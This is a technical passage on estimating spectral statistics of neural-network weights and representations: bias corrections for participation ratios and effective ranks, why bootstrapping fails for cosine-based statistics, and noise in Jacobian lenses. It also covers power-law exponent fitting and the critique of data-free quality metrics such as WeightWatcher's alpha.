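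Token vectors usually have unequal lengths, so the corrected ratio is the average product of two vectors' squared lengths divided by their average squared dot product, with both averages taken over distinct pairs. Unequal lengths also make the original bias worse. If 20 of 2,000 vectors are ten times as long as the rest, the self-pairs of those 20 dominate the sum, and the uncorrected ratio can't exceed about 78, however evenly the vectors' directions are spread. Centring complicates the correction because the sample mean includes every vector. The centred version needs averages over up to four distinct vectors, and Chun and colleagues give the full expressions and release code for them.

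They also tested the correction on a Llama 3 base model with *d* = 4,096. For each of nine languages, they took the hidden vector at the last token of each of 483 sentences, then computed the ratio from only a tenth of the sentences. The uncorrected ratio was much too low but kept the overall shape of the curve across layers, while the corrected ratio showed finer differences between layers. Correcting for the number of sentences alone worked as well as correcting for both dimensions, as expected when every coordinate is available. The test shows that the estimate is stable as the sample shrinks, but it can't show that the estimate is right because the true value is unknown for a real model.

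Whether to report the corrected value depends on the target. A released dictionary of 50,000 isotropic vectors has a participation ratio of 3,786, because the self-pairs are part of its matrix. Someone who used all 50,000 vectors has nothing to correct, while someone with a subsample should estimate *c* from it and then put *N* = 50,000 into the first formula. The population value, 4,096 here, is better for comparing SAE dictionaries of different sizes. It is about 4,096 for both random dictionaries in the previous section, which have 16,384 and 65,536 vectors.

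### The largest cosine has no such correction

Some papers report the cosine similarity of the most similar pair of vectors in a dictionary. This statistic grows with *N* because more pairs mean more chances of an extreme value. Among *m* random pairs, the largest cosine is a little below √(2 ln *m* / *d*). At *d* = 4,096, it is typically 0.078 for 2,000 random vectors (2 million pairs) and 0.095 for 50,000 (1.25 billion pairs).

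A cosine of 0.085 would have about a 5 percent chance of occurring in the smaller set, but about 30 random pairs would exceed it in the larger set. The threshold for calling two vectors related therefore has to rise with the number of pairs searched.

The largest cosine in a subsample is only a lower bound on the largest in the full dictionary, and there is no general way to estimate the full dictionary's maximum from a subsample. For example, if a dictionary of 50,000 vectors contains one pair of exact duplicates, a random sample of 2,000 will include both only 0.16 percent of the time.

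### Why the bootstrap fails here

The usual way to put an error bar on a statistic is the bootstrap, which means drawing *N* vectors with replacement from the *N* available, recomputing the statistic, and repeating this many times. The bootstrap works well for a median, but it can distort statistics based on cosines between vectors, because some vectors appear more than once in each resample and two copies of a vector have a cosine of 1.

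Any two positions in a resample hold the same vector with probability 1/*N*, so the bootstrap adds the self-pair bias a second time. For 2,000 isotropic vectors at *d* = 4,096, this lowers the participation ratio from 1,344 to about 804. Nearly all the resamples would fall between 780 and 830, a narrow interval that contains neither the measured value nor the population value. If the code counts two copies of a vector as different vectors, applying the distinct-pair correction to each resample only brings the ratio back to about 1,344, the uncorrected value. The bootstrap distorts the largest cosine even more, making it 1 in practically every resample.

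If the dictionary is much larger than the sample, drawing new samples without replacement is best. If no more vectors are available, one can draw random halves of the sample without replacement and compute the corrected ratio on each. For statistics that behave roughly like averages, the spread across these halves is about equal to the standard error of the full sample. One can also keep the bootstrap but record where each vector came from and leave out pairs that are two copies of the same vector.

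None of this is necessary if the analysis used every vector in the file, because the statistic then has no sampling error over vectors. Any remaining uncertainty comes from how the vectors were fitted or trained.

### Matching another paper's sample

Suppose a paper reports an effective rank for 2,000 token vectors, and a reader has all 50,000. The reader can compute it on a random sample of 2,000, using the paper's formula and only the corrections it used, and repeat this with perhaps 20 random seeds. The spread of the results shows how much difference could come from the random choice of vectors. If the published value is well outside that spread, sample size alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

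The next step is to plot the statistic against *N*. For unit vectors, one divided by the participation ratio follows a straight line when plotted against 1/*N*, with intercept *c* and slope 1 − *c*, which is usually close to 1. A much steeper line means that the vectors have unequal lengths. The line can also be used to estimate *N* when a paper doesn't state it. For example, if a dictionary has *c* = 1/400 and the published ratio is 333, *N* was probably about 2,000, provided that everything else matches.

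Judging by eye whether such a curve has levelled off is risky. Going from 40,000 to 50,000 isotropic vectors at *d* = 4,096 raises the ratio by only 2 percent but leaves it almost 8 percent below its limit. Chun and colleagues saw a related problem in brain recordings. When they increased the number of stimuli but not of neurons, the uncorrected ratio levelled off at too low a value, because the bias from sampling too few neurons remained. Some power-law analyses sample rows and columns together, which brings back both sources of bias.

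Two studies can use the same sample size but select the vectors differently. Many tokenizers number tokens roughly from most to least frequent, so the first 2,000 rows of an unembedding are not a random sample of the vocabulary. Some unembeddings also have unused rows at the end, which developers add to reach a convenient size.

Stratified sampling gives some vectors more weight by design. For their MLP-gain measurements, Gurnee and colleagues sorted SAE vectors by how strongly each one singles out a few tokens and took 2,000 from each of six groups. The top group covered 1 percent of the dictionary and the bottom group 50 percent. They analysed the groups separately, but pooling them would give the top 1 percent a sixth of the weight. Suppose the mean squared cosine were 0.1 between vectors in the top group and 0.001 for all other pairs. The corrected participation ratio would be 990 for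 a random sample of the dictionary and 267 for the pooled groups.

Reweighting can undo this. Each vector's weight is its group's share of the dictionary divided by its share of the sample, so here each vector in the top group would get a weight of 0.06 and each in the bottom group a weight of 3. Chun and colleagues show how to include such weights in the distinct-pair averages. But reweighting can't correct for vectors that had no chance of being selected, such as those for rare tokens when only frequent ones were sampled.

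### The J-space effective-rank curve

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues plot an effective rank of the J-lens token vectors, the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, for each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They count the dimensions needed to account for "a given share" of these vectors' variance, then divide by *d*. The count is defined in the same way as the 90% dimension, but the share may not be 90 percent. The fraction is small in the early layers, rises sharply about a third of the way through the model, and rises again, less steeply, near the output.

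Gurnee and colleagues use the curve, along with several other measurements, to locate the start of the workspace. They also use the curve to explain why early J-lens vectors are nearly orthogonal to the logit lens's vectors, and why the attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between positions are concentrated in the first half of the workspace.

Neither the caption nor the accompanying passage gives the share of variance or the number of token vectors, or indicates whether the vectors were centred or scaled to the same length. The 2,000 directions were used for the MLP-gain measurement, so there is no reason to assume the same number here.

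The unstated share of variance could alone change the shape of the curve. Suppose that at some layer with *d* = 4,096, one direction holds 85 percent of the variance and the rest is spread equally over the others. The effective dimension is then 1 if the required share is 80 percent, and 1,366, about a third of *d*, if it is 90 percent.

The number of vectors is less of a threat to the paper's conclusion. *N* vectors can't have an effective dimension above *N*, so the plotted fraction can't exceed *N*/*d*. Gurnee and colleagues describe the workspace vectors as spanning most of the residual stream, so *N* must have been more than half of Sonnet 4.5's unpublished width. If they used the same *N* at every layer, this limit was also constant and can't have caused the rise. A small sample would have made the rise look smaller than it is.

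Outsiders can't reproduce the curve without the weights of Sonnet 4.5, but they can replicate it on an open model, and they don't need to subsample. The nonzero eigenvalues for the whole vocabulary are those of the *d*-by-*d* matrix

$$J_\ell^\top \left(W_U^\top W_U\right) J_\ell ,$$

and the part in brackets is the same for every layer. Since the original choices are unknown, a replication should try several. Three shares of variance, with and without centring and with and without scaling to unit length, give 12 curves. If the sharp rise appears at the same depth in all of them, the missing details don't matter for the claim about where the workspace starts. At the target layer, $J_\ell$ is the identity or a multiple of it, so each curve should end at the value for the unembedding itself.

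### Prompts are a second sample

The token vectors all depend on the same fitted matrix $J_\ell$, so errors in that matrix affect all of them. Using the whole vocabulary instead of 2,000 tokens does not reduce these errors, which depend on how many prompts were used in the fit.

In lenses fitted to GPT-2 medium (24 layers, *d* = 1,024) on 128-token passages of Wikipedia text, the error relative to the size of the matrix fell in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. The error was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy. A lens file with one prompt count for all its layers is therefore not equally accurate at every layer. These results come from one small model, and the ratio between layers may differ in others.

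A lens can be good enough for reading words with far fewer prompts than its spectrum needs to stabilize. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 and found that the J-lens recovered known intermediate concepts better than the logit lens with as few as 10 prompts, and that adding more brought modest gains. But by the 1/√*n* rule, the matrix error at 10 prompts is ten times that at 1,000, so their test doesn't show that 10 prompts are enough to estimate an effective rank.

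Ostrow and colleagues compared the 100 largest singular values of single-prompt Jacobians with those of the Jacobian averaged over prompts in four open models, and found that the average can differ greatly from the individual Jacobians. They explain this by treating each Jacobian as having a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to one context. Averaging keeps the shared part, while the specific parts mostly cancel if they respond to the same input in unrelated ways.

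With a finite number of prompts, the cancellation is incomplete because each prompt also pairs with itself. A small sample lowers the participation ratio for the same reason. Suppose the responses of two different contexts overlap by 1 percent of their average squared size. An average over 25 prompts then keeps 1/25 + (24/25) × 0.01, or about 5 percent, of the context-specific part's squared size, and an average over 1,000 prompts keeps 1.1 percent. More prompts can't lower it below 1 percent, so that remainder is part of the lens, not fitting noise.

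The method of averaging also affects the result. Gurnee and colleagues report that the per-prompt Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few prompts have unusually large values. They tried taking the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean, and leaving out prompts with very large Jacobians. Both reduce the influence of outliers, but the median of skewed values doesn't approach their mean as *n* grows, so people who choose different methods will still get different results however many prompts they use.

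### How fitting noise changes an effective rank

Suppose that a lens with *d* = 1,024 has ten singular values of 1 and the rest zero after the identity part is subtracted. Its participation ratio and stable rank are both 10, and its 90% dimension is 9. Adding random noise with half the Frobenius norm of the lens raises the stable rank to about 12 and the participation ratio to about 15, but it raises the 90% dimension to about 190. The noise makes up a fifth of the sum of the eigenvalues and is spread over a thousand directions, so many of them must be counted to reach 90 percent. Four times as many prompts would halve the noise and lower the participation ratio to about 11.

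Noise can raise or lower an effective rank. A random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has a 90% dimension of about 522, while the identity matrix of that size has a 90% dimension of 922, so enough noise would lower the value for a lens close to the identity. A few outlying prompts can also lower the effective rank if their errors lie mostly in a few directions.

The GPT-2 medium lenses needed between 562 and 858 of their 1,024 dimensions to capture 90 percent of the variance, depending on the layer. These numbers describe the matrices $J_\ell$, not the token vectors, so they aren't comparable with the J-space curve. They suggest that keeping only the strongest directions of these lenses wouldn't save much storage. But they don't show that the layers do something high-dimensional, because the residual stream's identity part could account for most of the spread. The strongest directions in these lenses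 had about ten times the gain of the residual path. An identity matrix with 10 directions raised to a gain of 10 needs 823 dimensions to capture 90 percent of the variance, and one with 30 such directions needs 625, both within the reported range.

Adding more of the identity matrix to the GPT-2 medium lenses improved their next-token predictions at every layer. This adjustment also changes a lens's effective rank, so anyone trying to reproduce that statistic from a released lens needs to know how much was added.

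Split halves show how much of a spectrum is noise. One fits two lenses, *A* and *B*, to separate halves of the prompts. Both contain the same underlying matrix, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other and leaves only the errors. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of the two lenses has a Frobenius norm of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert J_A - J_B \rVert_F .$$

A published cosine similarity between two fits gives a similar estimate. jeeva2812's two Olmo 3 lenses, each fitted to 25 prompts, had a cosine similarity of 0.987. If the errors in the two fits are independent and at right angles to the lens, this implies an error of about 11 percent of the lens's norm in each fit.

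An auditor can also use the halves to test individual directions. Each singular value of $J_A$ has an input direction *v* and an output direction *u*, and $u^\top J_B v$ measures how much of the same stretching appears in the other half. In the ten-direction example, this value would stay near 1 for the ten real directions and fall to about 0 for the rest. If a 90% dimension depends mostly on directions whose value falls to about 0, it describes the sample of prompts more than the model.

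It is possible to remove the noise bias from the participation ratio as well. Chun and colleagues do this for brain recordings by multiplying values from two repeated trials, so that independent errors average out to zero. The two halves of a lens can play the role of the trials. However, the sum of the squared eigenvalues involves four copies of the matrix, so each half enters it twice, and errors that are related across entries may not cancel completely. Fitting four lenses to separate quarters of the prompts avoids this, because one can use a different fit for each copy:

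$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J_A^\top J_B)\,\operatorname{tr}(J_C^\top J_D)}{\operatorname{tr}(J_A^\top J_B J_C^\top J_D)} .$$

The numerator and denominator are both unbiased because no error appears twice in either. The estimates scatter more, though, because each fit uses only a quarter of the prompts.

Some lenses depend on a third sample, the random projections used in place of each prompt's full Jacobian. Besides the Llama lens discussed earlier, Kameshr's *jspace-lenses* include one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with *d* = 3,584, which also uses 1,000 prompts and 32 projections. The file records these numbers as `n_prompts` and `n_proj`. If each prompt had its own projections, the projections alone would add an error of at least 33 percent of the lens's norm. Noise would then make up about a tenth of the sum of the eigenvalues, which could change a 90% dimension a lot. Splitting the prompts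 in half would reveal this error along with the error from the prompts, but only if the two halves used different projections.

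## Fitting power laws to eigenvalues

Norms and effective ranks summarize a whole spectrum. The power-law exponent, α, describes only its upper end, where it measures how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. Eigenvalues follow a power law above a cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$ if their density there is

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda \ge \lambda_{\min}.$$

With α = 2, one in ten of the eigenvalues above the cutoff is more than ten times the cutoff, compared with one in 100,000 with α = 6. A low α means a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change α, but α is still harder to reproduce than an effective rank because the analyst has to choose where the tail starts, and different estimators can give different values for the same tail.

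### Why some researchers read alpha as a sign of good training

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, and their software, WeightWatcher, computes α for each layer of a model without any data. *SETOL*, which Martin wrote with Christopher Hinrichs, sets out the argument. Before training, a layer's eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law and stop at its upper edge. As the layer learns, its weights pick up subtle correlations from the training data, which change the shape and scale of the spectrum. In a well-trained layer, the eigenvalues have a heavy tail that fits a power law, and α measures the tail's shape. In the theory, α = 2 corresponds to ideal learning and marks the boundary between generalizing and overfitting, comparable to a phase boundary in physics.

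The original theory described patterns observed in trained networks. *SETOL* tries to derive them from statistical mechanics, using some heuristic assumptions and spectra measured on real networks. It cites earlier findings that α follows trends in the test accuracy of published vision and language models. If so, α would be useful to anyone who can download a model but not its test data, or who has to choose which of several models to test. *SETOL* also reports that α agrees well with a second measure of layer quality derived from the theory, but both come from the same eigenvalues, so their agreement is not separate evidence about accuracy.

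In practice, users of the theory look for values between about 2 and 6. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026), a critique of the theory, describes the usual reading, in which most layers of a well-trained model fall in this range, a value above 6 indicates underfitting, and a value below 2 indicates overfitting or memorization.

### The Hill estimator

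If eigenvalues follow a power law above the cutoff, the logarithm of $\lambda/\lambda_{\min}$ averages 1/(α − 1). The Hill estimator turns this around. It sorts the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, keeps the top *k*, and uses the next one as the cutoff:

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{k+1})}.$$

For eigenvalues 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, keeping the top two makes 4 the cutoff. The sum is ln(16/4) + ln(8/4) = 2.08, so the estimate is 1 + 2/2.08 = 1.96. Keeping three gives 1.72, and keeping four gives 1.58. The estimates keep falling because each eigenvalue is half the one before, which is not a power law. With a true power law, the estimates would scatter around one value as *k*, the number of eigenvalues kept, changed, so plotting them against *k* is a useful first check.

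*Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki, 2024) describes a closely related maximum likelihood estimator that counts the cutoff eigenvalue as part of the tail. This adds nothing to the sum but raises the count by one, so cutoffs of 4, 2 and 1 give α values of 2.44, 1.96 and 1.72. An α of 1.96 could therefore come from the top two eigenvalues if a program excludes the cutoff value, or from the top four if it includes it. In a tail of 50 eigenvalues, the difference is only 2 percent of α − 1.

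The number of eigenvalues in the tail, *k*, also limits the precision of the estimated α. If they were independent draws from a power law, the standard error would be about (α − 1)/√*k*. An α of 4 would then have a standard error of 0.15 with 400 tail eigenvalues and 0.6 with 25.

### Choosing the cutoff

Most software chooses the cutoff by a goodness-of-fit search. It tries each eigenvalue as the cutoff, estimates α from the values at or above it, and calculates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and the actual share of values below any point. It then selects the cutoff with the smallest distance. In the five-value example, cutoffs of 8, 4, 2 and 1 have distances of 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.23, so the search selects 1, which keeps all five values and gives an α of 1.72.

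The last two distances are close, which is a common problem in real spectra. Several cutoffs may fit almost equally well, so a tiny change in the matrix can change which cutoff is selected and greatly alter α. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 random 512-by-512 layers from the default initialization of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and computed α for each with WeightWatcher. The median was 9.0, but the values ranged from 3.5 to 56.6, even though random matrices of this size have nearly identical spectra. The high values are consistent with cutoffs close to the spectrum's edge. The eigenvalues above such a cutoff are nearly equal, so their log ratios are close to zero and α is large.

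A fixed cutoff rule gives a very different α. If the Hill estimator keeps the upper half of the eigenvalues of a large random square matrix, the Marchenko-Pastur law implies an α of about 2.1, with hardly any scatter. The same untrained layer would look underfitted with one cutoff rule and close to ideal with another. A published α should come with its cutoff rule, and preferably the number of eigenvalues in the tail.

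### Regression on a log-log plot

Another way to estimate α is to plot each eigenvalue against its rank on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. If the line has slope −*s*, then α = 1 + 1/*s*. For the eigenvalues 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, ordinary least squares gives *s* = 1.68 and α = 1.60.

The result of a regression also depends on what it assumes about errors, as *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis* (Davidovich and Roudi, 2022) explains. Ordinary regression on logarithms treats an error of 10 percent as equally likely at every rank. A well-known study of the mouse visual cortex instead gave the eigenvalue at rank *r* a weight of 1/*r*, which Davidovich and Roudi discovered by reading the code. In the five-value example, those weights change α from 1.60 to 1.66. Fitting the curve to the eigenvalues without logarithms gives about 1.8, because errors in the largest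 values then have the most influence on the fit.

Davidovich and Roudi reanalysed the recordings from that study, whose conclusion depended on whether the slope was above a theoretical bound. Their estimates of the slope varied with the error model, the range of ranks and the recording. For responses to natural images, the estimates varied too much to show whether the slope was above the bound, but for simpler images every estimate was far above it. An uncertain exponent can therefore still support a claim about a threshold if the exponent is far enough from the threshold. A layer with α = 4 is much more clearly above 2 than a layer with α = 2.1.

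### Translating between conventions

Papers use "exponent" for several different slopes, and some use α for more than one of them. The table gives the value of each slope for a spectrum whose eigenvalue density has α = 3.

| What the exponent describes | Formula | Value when α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of eigenvalues | α | 3 |
| Share of eigenvalues above a given size | α − 1 | 2 |
| Density of singular values | 2α − 1 | 5 |
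| Eigenvalue against rank | 1/(α − 1) | 0.5 |
| Singular value against rank | 1/(2(α − 1)) | 0.25 |

The third row follows from $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Since $d\lambda = 2\sigma\,d\sigma$, an eigenvalue density proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$ becomes a singular value density proportional to $\sigma^{-2\alpha}\cdot\sigma$, or $\sigma^{-(2\alpha-1)}$. The exponent range of 2 to 6 for eigenvalues therefore becomes 3 to 11 for singular values. For the rank plot, if $\lambda_r \propto r^{-s}$, the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/s}$. Differentiating gives a density proportional to $\lambda^{-(1+1/s)}$.

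The rank slope increases as α decreases, because a steeper line means a heavier tail. Davidovich and Roudi use α for the rank slope, as is usual in neuroscience. Their α of 1 corresponds to 2 in WeightWatcher's convention, and their 1.25 corresponds to 1.8.

The added 1 in the estimator causes another mismatch. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* prints the Hill estimator with it, while Mason-Williams and colleagues print the maximum likelihood formula without it. Mason-Williams and colleagues got their numbers from WeightWatcher, which may not use the formula they printed. Without the 1, the Hill estimates in the example would be 0.96, 0.72 and 0.58. The estimator with the added 1 can't return a value below 1, so a published value below 1 must follow another convention.

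### The effect of a matrix's shape

Even with the same estimator and cutoff rule, α depends on the shape of the matrix. A long, narrow random matrix has a more concentrated spectrum than a square one, so its tail looks lighter. Keeping the upper half of the eigenvalues gives an α of about 3.8 for a random 512-by-100 matrix and 2.1 for a random square matrix, though neither has been trained. The final layer of a ResNet-18 image classifier with 100 classes has this 512-by-100 shape, so α can make it look undertrained next to square layers.

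*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* proposes a correction called FARMS, for fixed-aspect-ratio matrix subsampling. It slides a window of fixed shape over each weight matrix, computes the eigenvalues of every submatrix, pools them, and fits one α to the pooled list. For convolutional layers, which have four-dimensional weights, FARMS averages several estimates of α. In randomly initialized ResNet-34 and VGG-19 models, the usual method gave some layers a much higher α than others, and the final layer's α rose as the model got wider. With FARMS, all layers had nearly the same α.

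The paper also reports an experiment that trained a small network to imitate a simple target function, using hidden layers of different widths, and measured how closely the learned weights aligned with the target. The theory predicts a negative correlation between α and this alignment. The measured correlation was −0.89 with FARMS and −0.51 without it.

Most of the paper's tests use α to make decisions about layers. AlphaPruning, an earlier method, removes more weights from layers with a higher α. With 80 percent of its weights removed this way, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 96.0 on Wikipedia text. Measuring α with FARMS lowered this to 79.4. A related method sets each layer's learning rate from α. It originally excluded layers with extreme shapes, and including them lowered the accuracy of a VGG-19 image classifier from 74.2 to 73.2 percent.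 With FARMS and all layers included, the accuracy was 74.3 percent.

A reproduction that uses FARMS also has to match the shape, size, number and positions of the windows. In the LLaMA-7B test, the researchers tried windows of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,096 on a side, with 5, 10, 15 or 20 sampling steps. The perplexity of 79.4 was the best of these 16 results and came from windows of 2,000 and 10 steps. The worst was 99.2, from windows of 500 and 15 steps, which was slightly worse than not using FARMS. All 12 results with larger windows were below 90, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single setting, although its size varies with the settings.

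The paper argues that a submatrix will very probably capture a learned direction, because such a direction spreads over the whole matrix. But the submatrix captures it at lower strength, so small windows are likely to do badly. In a square window, a direction's singular value shrinks in proportion to the window's side, while the edge of the random part shrinks only with the square root of the side. For example, a direction twice as strong as the random edge in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix falls to 1.4 times the edge in a 2,000-by-2,000 window and 0.7 times the edge in a 500-by-500 window, where it barely stands out. FARMS thus makes the shapes comparable but can hide weaker directions, and two papers that use different windows will get different values of α.

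### Subsampling and rival distributions

Taking a random subset of a matrix's eigenvalues doesn't change the shape of their density, so it makes the estimate of α less precise without shifting it much. A submatrix's eigenvalues generally aren't a subset of the full matrix's, so their density can have a different shape.

Sormunen and colleagues studied a third kind of subsampling, common in biology and network science, in which each value is a count and the sample catches only part of it, as when an ecologist sees only some of the individuals of a species. Weight matrices aren't subsampled this way, but the study shows how standard fitting methods behave when the lower part of the data departs from a power law. The researchers simulated 100,000 values from power laws with known exponents and kept between 10 and 100 percent of each count. Two estimators stayed fairly accurate even at 10 percent.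 The Hill and maximum likelihood estimates moved further from the true exponent as the samples got thinner and the exponent got larger. For exponents near 3, the goodness-of-fit search consistently put the cutoff at the smallest possible value, where the thinned data clearly bent away from a power law. When the original data contained only large values, the errors were negligible.

Identifying the type of distribution was harder than estimating the exponent. The maximum likelihood tests rejected many samples that did come from power laws. A rival method classified most samples from one lognormal distribution (a distribution in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve) as power laws, even before any thinning. An accurate-looking α is therefore weak evidence of a power law, and fitting any list of positive numbers will yield an α.

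Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this on trained weights by comparing a power law with four alternatives for each layer. They used likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the data are under one distribution than under another. A stretched exponential falls off more slowly than an ordinary exponential, and a truncated power law has an exponential cutoff at the top. The table totals their results for 345 layers of two image models (ResNet-34 and ViT) and three language models (GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B).

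| Alternative | Power law fits better | Alternative fits better | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Lognormal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Truncated power law | 0 | 50 | 295 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |

One of the 20 counts behind the "Alternative fits better" column seems to be a misprint. The paper reports 17 ResNet-34 layers for the truncated power law, but only 14 is consistent with the percentage it reports and the total of 37 layers, so the table uses 14.

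The tests were inconclusive for most layers, so they don't show that the power law is wrong. For 88 percent of layers, they couldn't even distinguish it from an exponential, which is not heavy-tailed. Most tails probably contain too few eigenvalues to tell the distributions apart. The power law never beat the truncated power law, but this means little, because an ordinary power law is a special case of a truncated one and can never fit better.

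The results for small networks were clearer. The researchers pooled each layer's eigenvalues across 100 networks trained in the same way, giving up to 51,200 values per layer. The lognormal, the truncated power law and the stretched exponential all fitted significantly better than a power law in all six layers, while the exponential fitted worse in five. With that many values, a test can detect even slight departures from a power law, so α may still be a fair summary of how heavy the tails are. But α is harder to interpret as a critical exponent in the physics sense if the tail isn't a power law.

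### Changing the weights without changing the function

Mason-Williams and colleagues start their main argument from a property of ReLU networks, in which each neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. Take a network with two layers,

$$\phi(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

Multiplying $W_1$ by a positive number *b* and dividing $W_2$ by *b* leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU(*bz*) = *b* ReLU(*z*). The eigenvalues of the first layer grow by a factor of *b*², and those of the second shrink by the same factor. Any norm of either layer can therefore take any positive value without changing the outputs, so a norm alone can't measure how well the layer has learned.

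The paper's claim that averaging over the two layers leads to the same conclusion is false for log norms. Suppose the layers' largest eigenvalues are 9 and 4. With *b* = 10 they become 900 and 0.04. Each layer's log norm changes, but the product of the eigenvalues is still 36, so this particular change leaves the average log norm unchanged.

Rescaling a whole layer leaves α unchanged, so the paper's theorem does not cover α. But rescaling neurons separately can change it. Multiplying each hidden neuron's incoming weights by its own positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, again leaves the outputs exactly the same. If $W_1$ is the 5-by-5 identity matrix, its eigenvalues are all equal, so the log ratios are zero and α is infinite. Multiplying the five neurons' incoming weights by 4, 2√2, 2, √2 and 1 gives eigenvalues of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the Hill estimate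 from the top four is 1.58. Folding normalization gains into a matrix can also change α, because it rescales the columns by different amounts. A defender of the theory could answer that it applies to weights as produced by training, and that training wouldn't produce such a rescaling.

### Replacing trained layers with random ones

Some trained layers are replaceable, and Mason-Williams and colleagues used this to test α on ordinary networks. They either reset a layer to the values it had before training (re-initialization) or filled it with new random numbers from the same distribution (re-randomization). They measured the network's accuracy and the replaced layer's α.

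They first trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 neurons to recognize handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. The networks averaged 96.8 percent accuracy, and each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. Re-initializing the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, while re-initializing the first lowered it by 40. Re-randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to about chance. Yet α varied widely in both conditions, and its average rank correlation with accuracy was −0.05.

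The researchers then re-randomized single layers of published models, ten times per layer except in Pythia-1B, where they did it once per layer. They report average results for each type of layer. For the four transformers, the table shows the fused query, key and value matrices. For ResNet-34, which has no attention, it shows the second convolution in each block.

| Model | Original accuracy | Original mean α | Accuracy after replacing one layer | Mean α of the replaced layer |
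|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 3.4 | 36.4% | 23.9 |
| ViT | 79.1% | 4.3 | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 3.9 | 36.5% | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 4.0 | 43.6% | 22.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | 4.8 | 41.6% | 33.6 |

Replacing a trained attention matrix in GPT-2 Large with random numbers can cause almost no loss in performance while raising that layer's α far above 6. The average rank correlations between α and performance were close to zero in ResNet-34, ViT and GPT-2, and −0.13 in GPT-2 Large. Mason-Williams and colleagues found similarly little predictive value in other statistics, including the spectral norm, the stable rank and an entropy of the eigenvalues.

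The replacements don't preserve the function exactly. Re-initializing the third layer of the MNIST networks left 96 percent of predictions the same but raised the loss by 0.3, so the networks' confidence had changed. Pythia-1B lost 6 points out of 48 when an attention matrix was re-randomized, and 15 when the first MLP matrix was.

These experiments are good evidence against using a single layer's α to judge how much the model depends on that layer. They are weaker evidence against other uses of α. A re-initialized layer and a re-randomized layer are both random draws from the same distribution, and they differ only in how they fit the other layers, which trained alongside one of them. No statistic computed from the layer alone could reliably distinguish them, so α was bound to fail this test. A high α on a replaced layer is also correct in a sense, because that layer is untrained. Comparing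 which neurons activate before and after the replacement predicts accuracy much better, with a correlation of −0.78, but that comparison uses test data and the original layer, which α does not.

Second, WeightWatcher's users often average α over a whole model. Changing α from about 4 to 23 in one of GPT-2 Large's 145 layers raises the average only from 4.0 to 4.1. The model still works and its average is in the expected range, so this result doesn't contradict the theory.

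The paper also has a table that treats an α between 2 and 6 as a test for good layers, meaning layers whose replacement keeps accuracy within 10 percent of the original. For GPT-2, the table gives a true positive rate of 0.714 and a false positive rate of 0.901. But only seven of the re-randomized GPT-2 layers had an α in the range, and 0.714 is five sevenths. The rates therefore seem to be shares of the layers inside and outside the range, rather than shares of the good and bad layers. On this reading, five of the seven layers inside the range were good, as were 90 percent of those outside it. For GPT-2 Large, the figures are seven of eight and 97 percent. The paper's conclusion still holds, because being in the range was no advantage, but an auditor who recomputed the rates from their usual definitions would not match the table.

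### Controlling alpha across a whole network

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the average α directly by controlling the spectrum of every layer, though only in the small MNIST networks. Any matrix can be written as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where *U* and *V* hold directions and Σ holds the singular values. They fixed Σ to give an α of 2–6, 10–12, or 18–20, and trained only *U* and *V*. The group with the highest α reached 90.2 percent accuracy, and they report no meaningful difference among the groups. All three groups did worse than ordinary networks, which they attribute to the fixed singular values.

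In a second experiment, they started ten networks with every singular value equal to 1 and trained different parts of them. Training only the directions gave 95.5 percent accuracy, while the average α stayed near 100,000. Training only the singular values lowered α to 10 but gave 37 percent accuracy. Training everything gave 97.5 percent accuracy, with an average α of 34. A network can therefore do well at this task with an average α far above 6.

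In that last case α did fall, from 249 after the first pass through the data to 34 after the thirtieth, as accuracy rose. This fits a weaker form of the theory, in which training tends to lower α but the final value also depends on where it started. A third experiment, which trained 410 networks with different starting spectra, supports this, because the final α rose with the initial α. Networks with ordinary random starts ended between 2 and 6, and some with a higher initial α learned well but ended above 6. The paper concludes that α tends to be between 2 and 6 in published models partly because developers initialize and train them in similar ways.

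### Reproducing alpha and predicting quality

An α can be reproducible without predicting anything. The standard fit involves no randomness, so two people who use the same tensor, estimator and cutoff rule should get the same α to several digits. If they use slightly different files, such as a 16-bit and a 32-bit copy, α can jump even though the norms barely change, because the cutoff search is unstable. Comparing the two tail sizes would show whether the search had selected a different cutoff.

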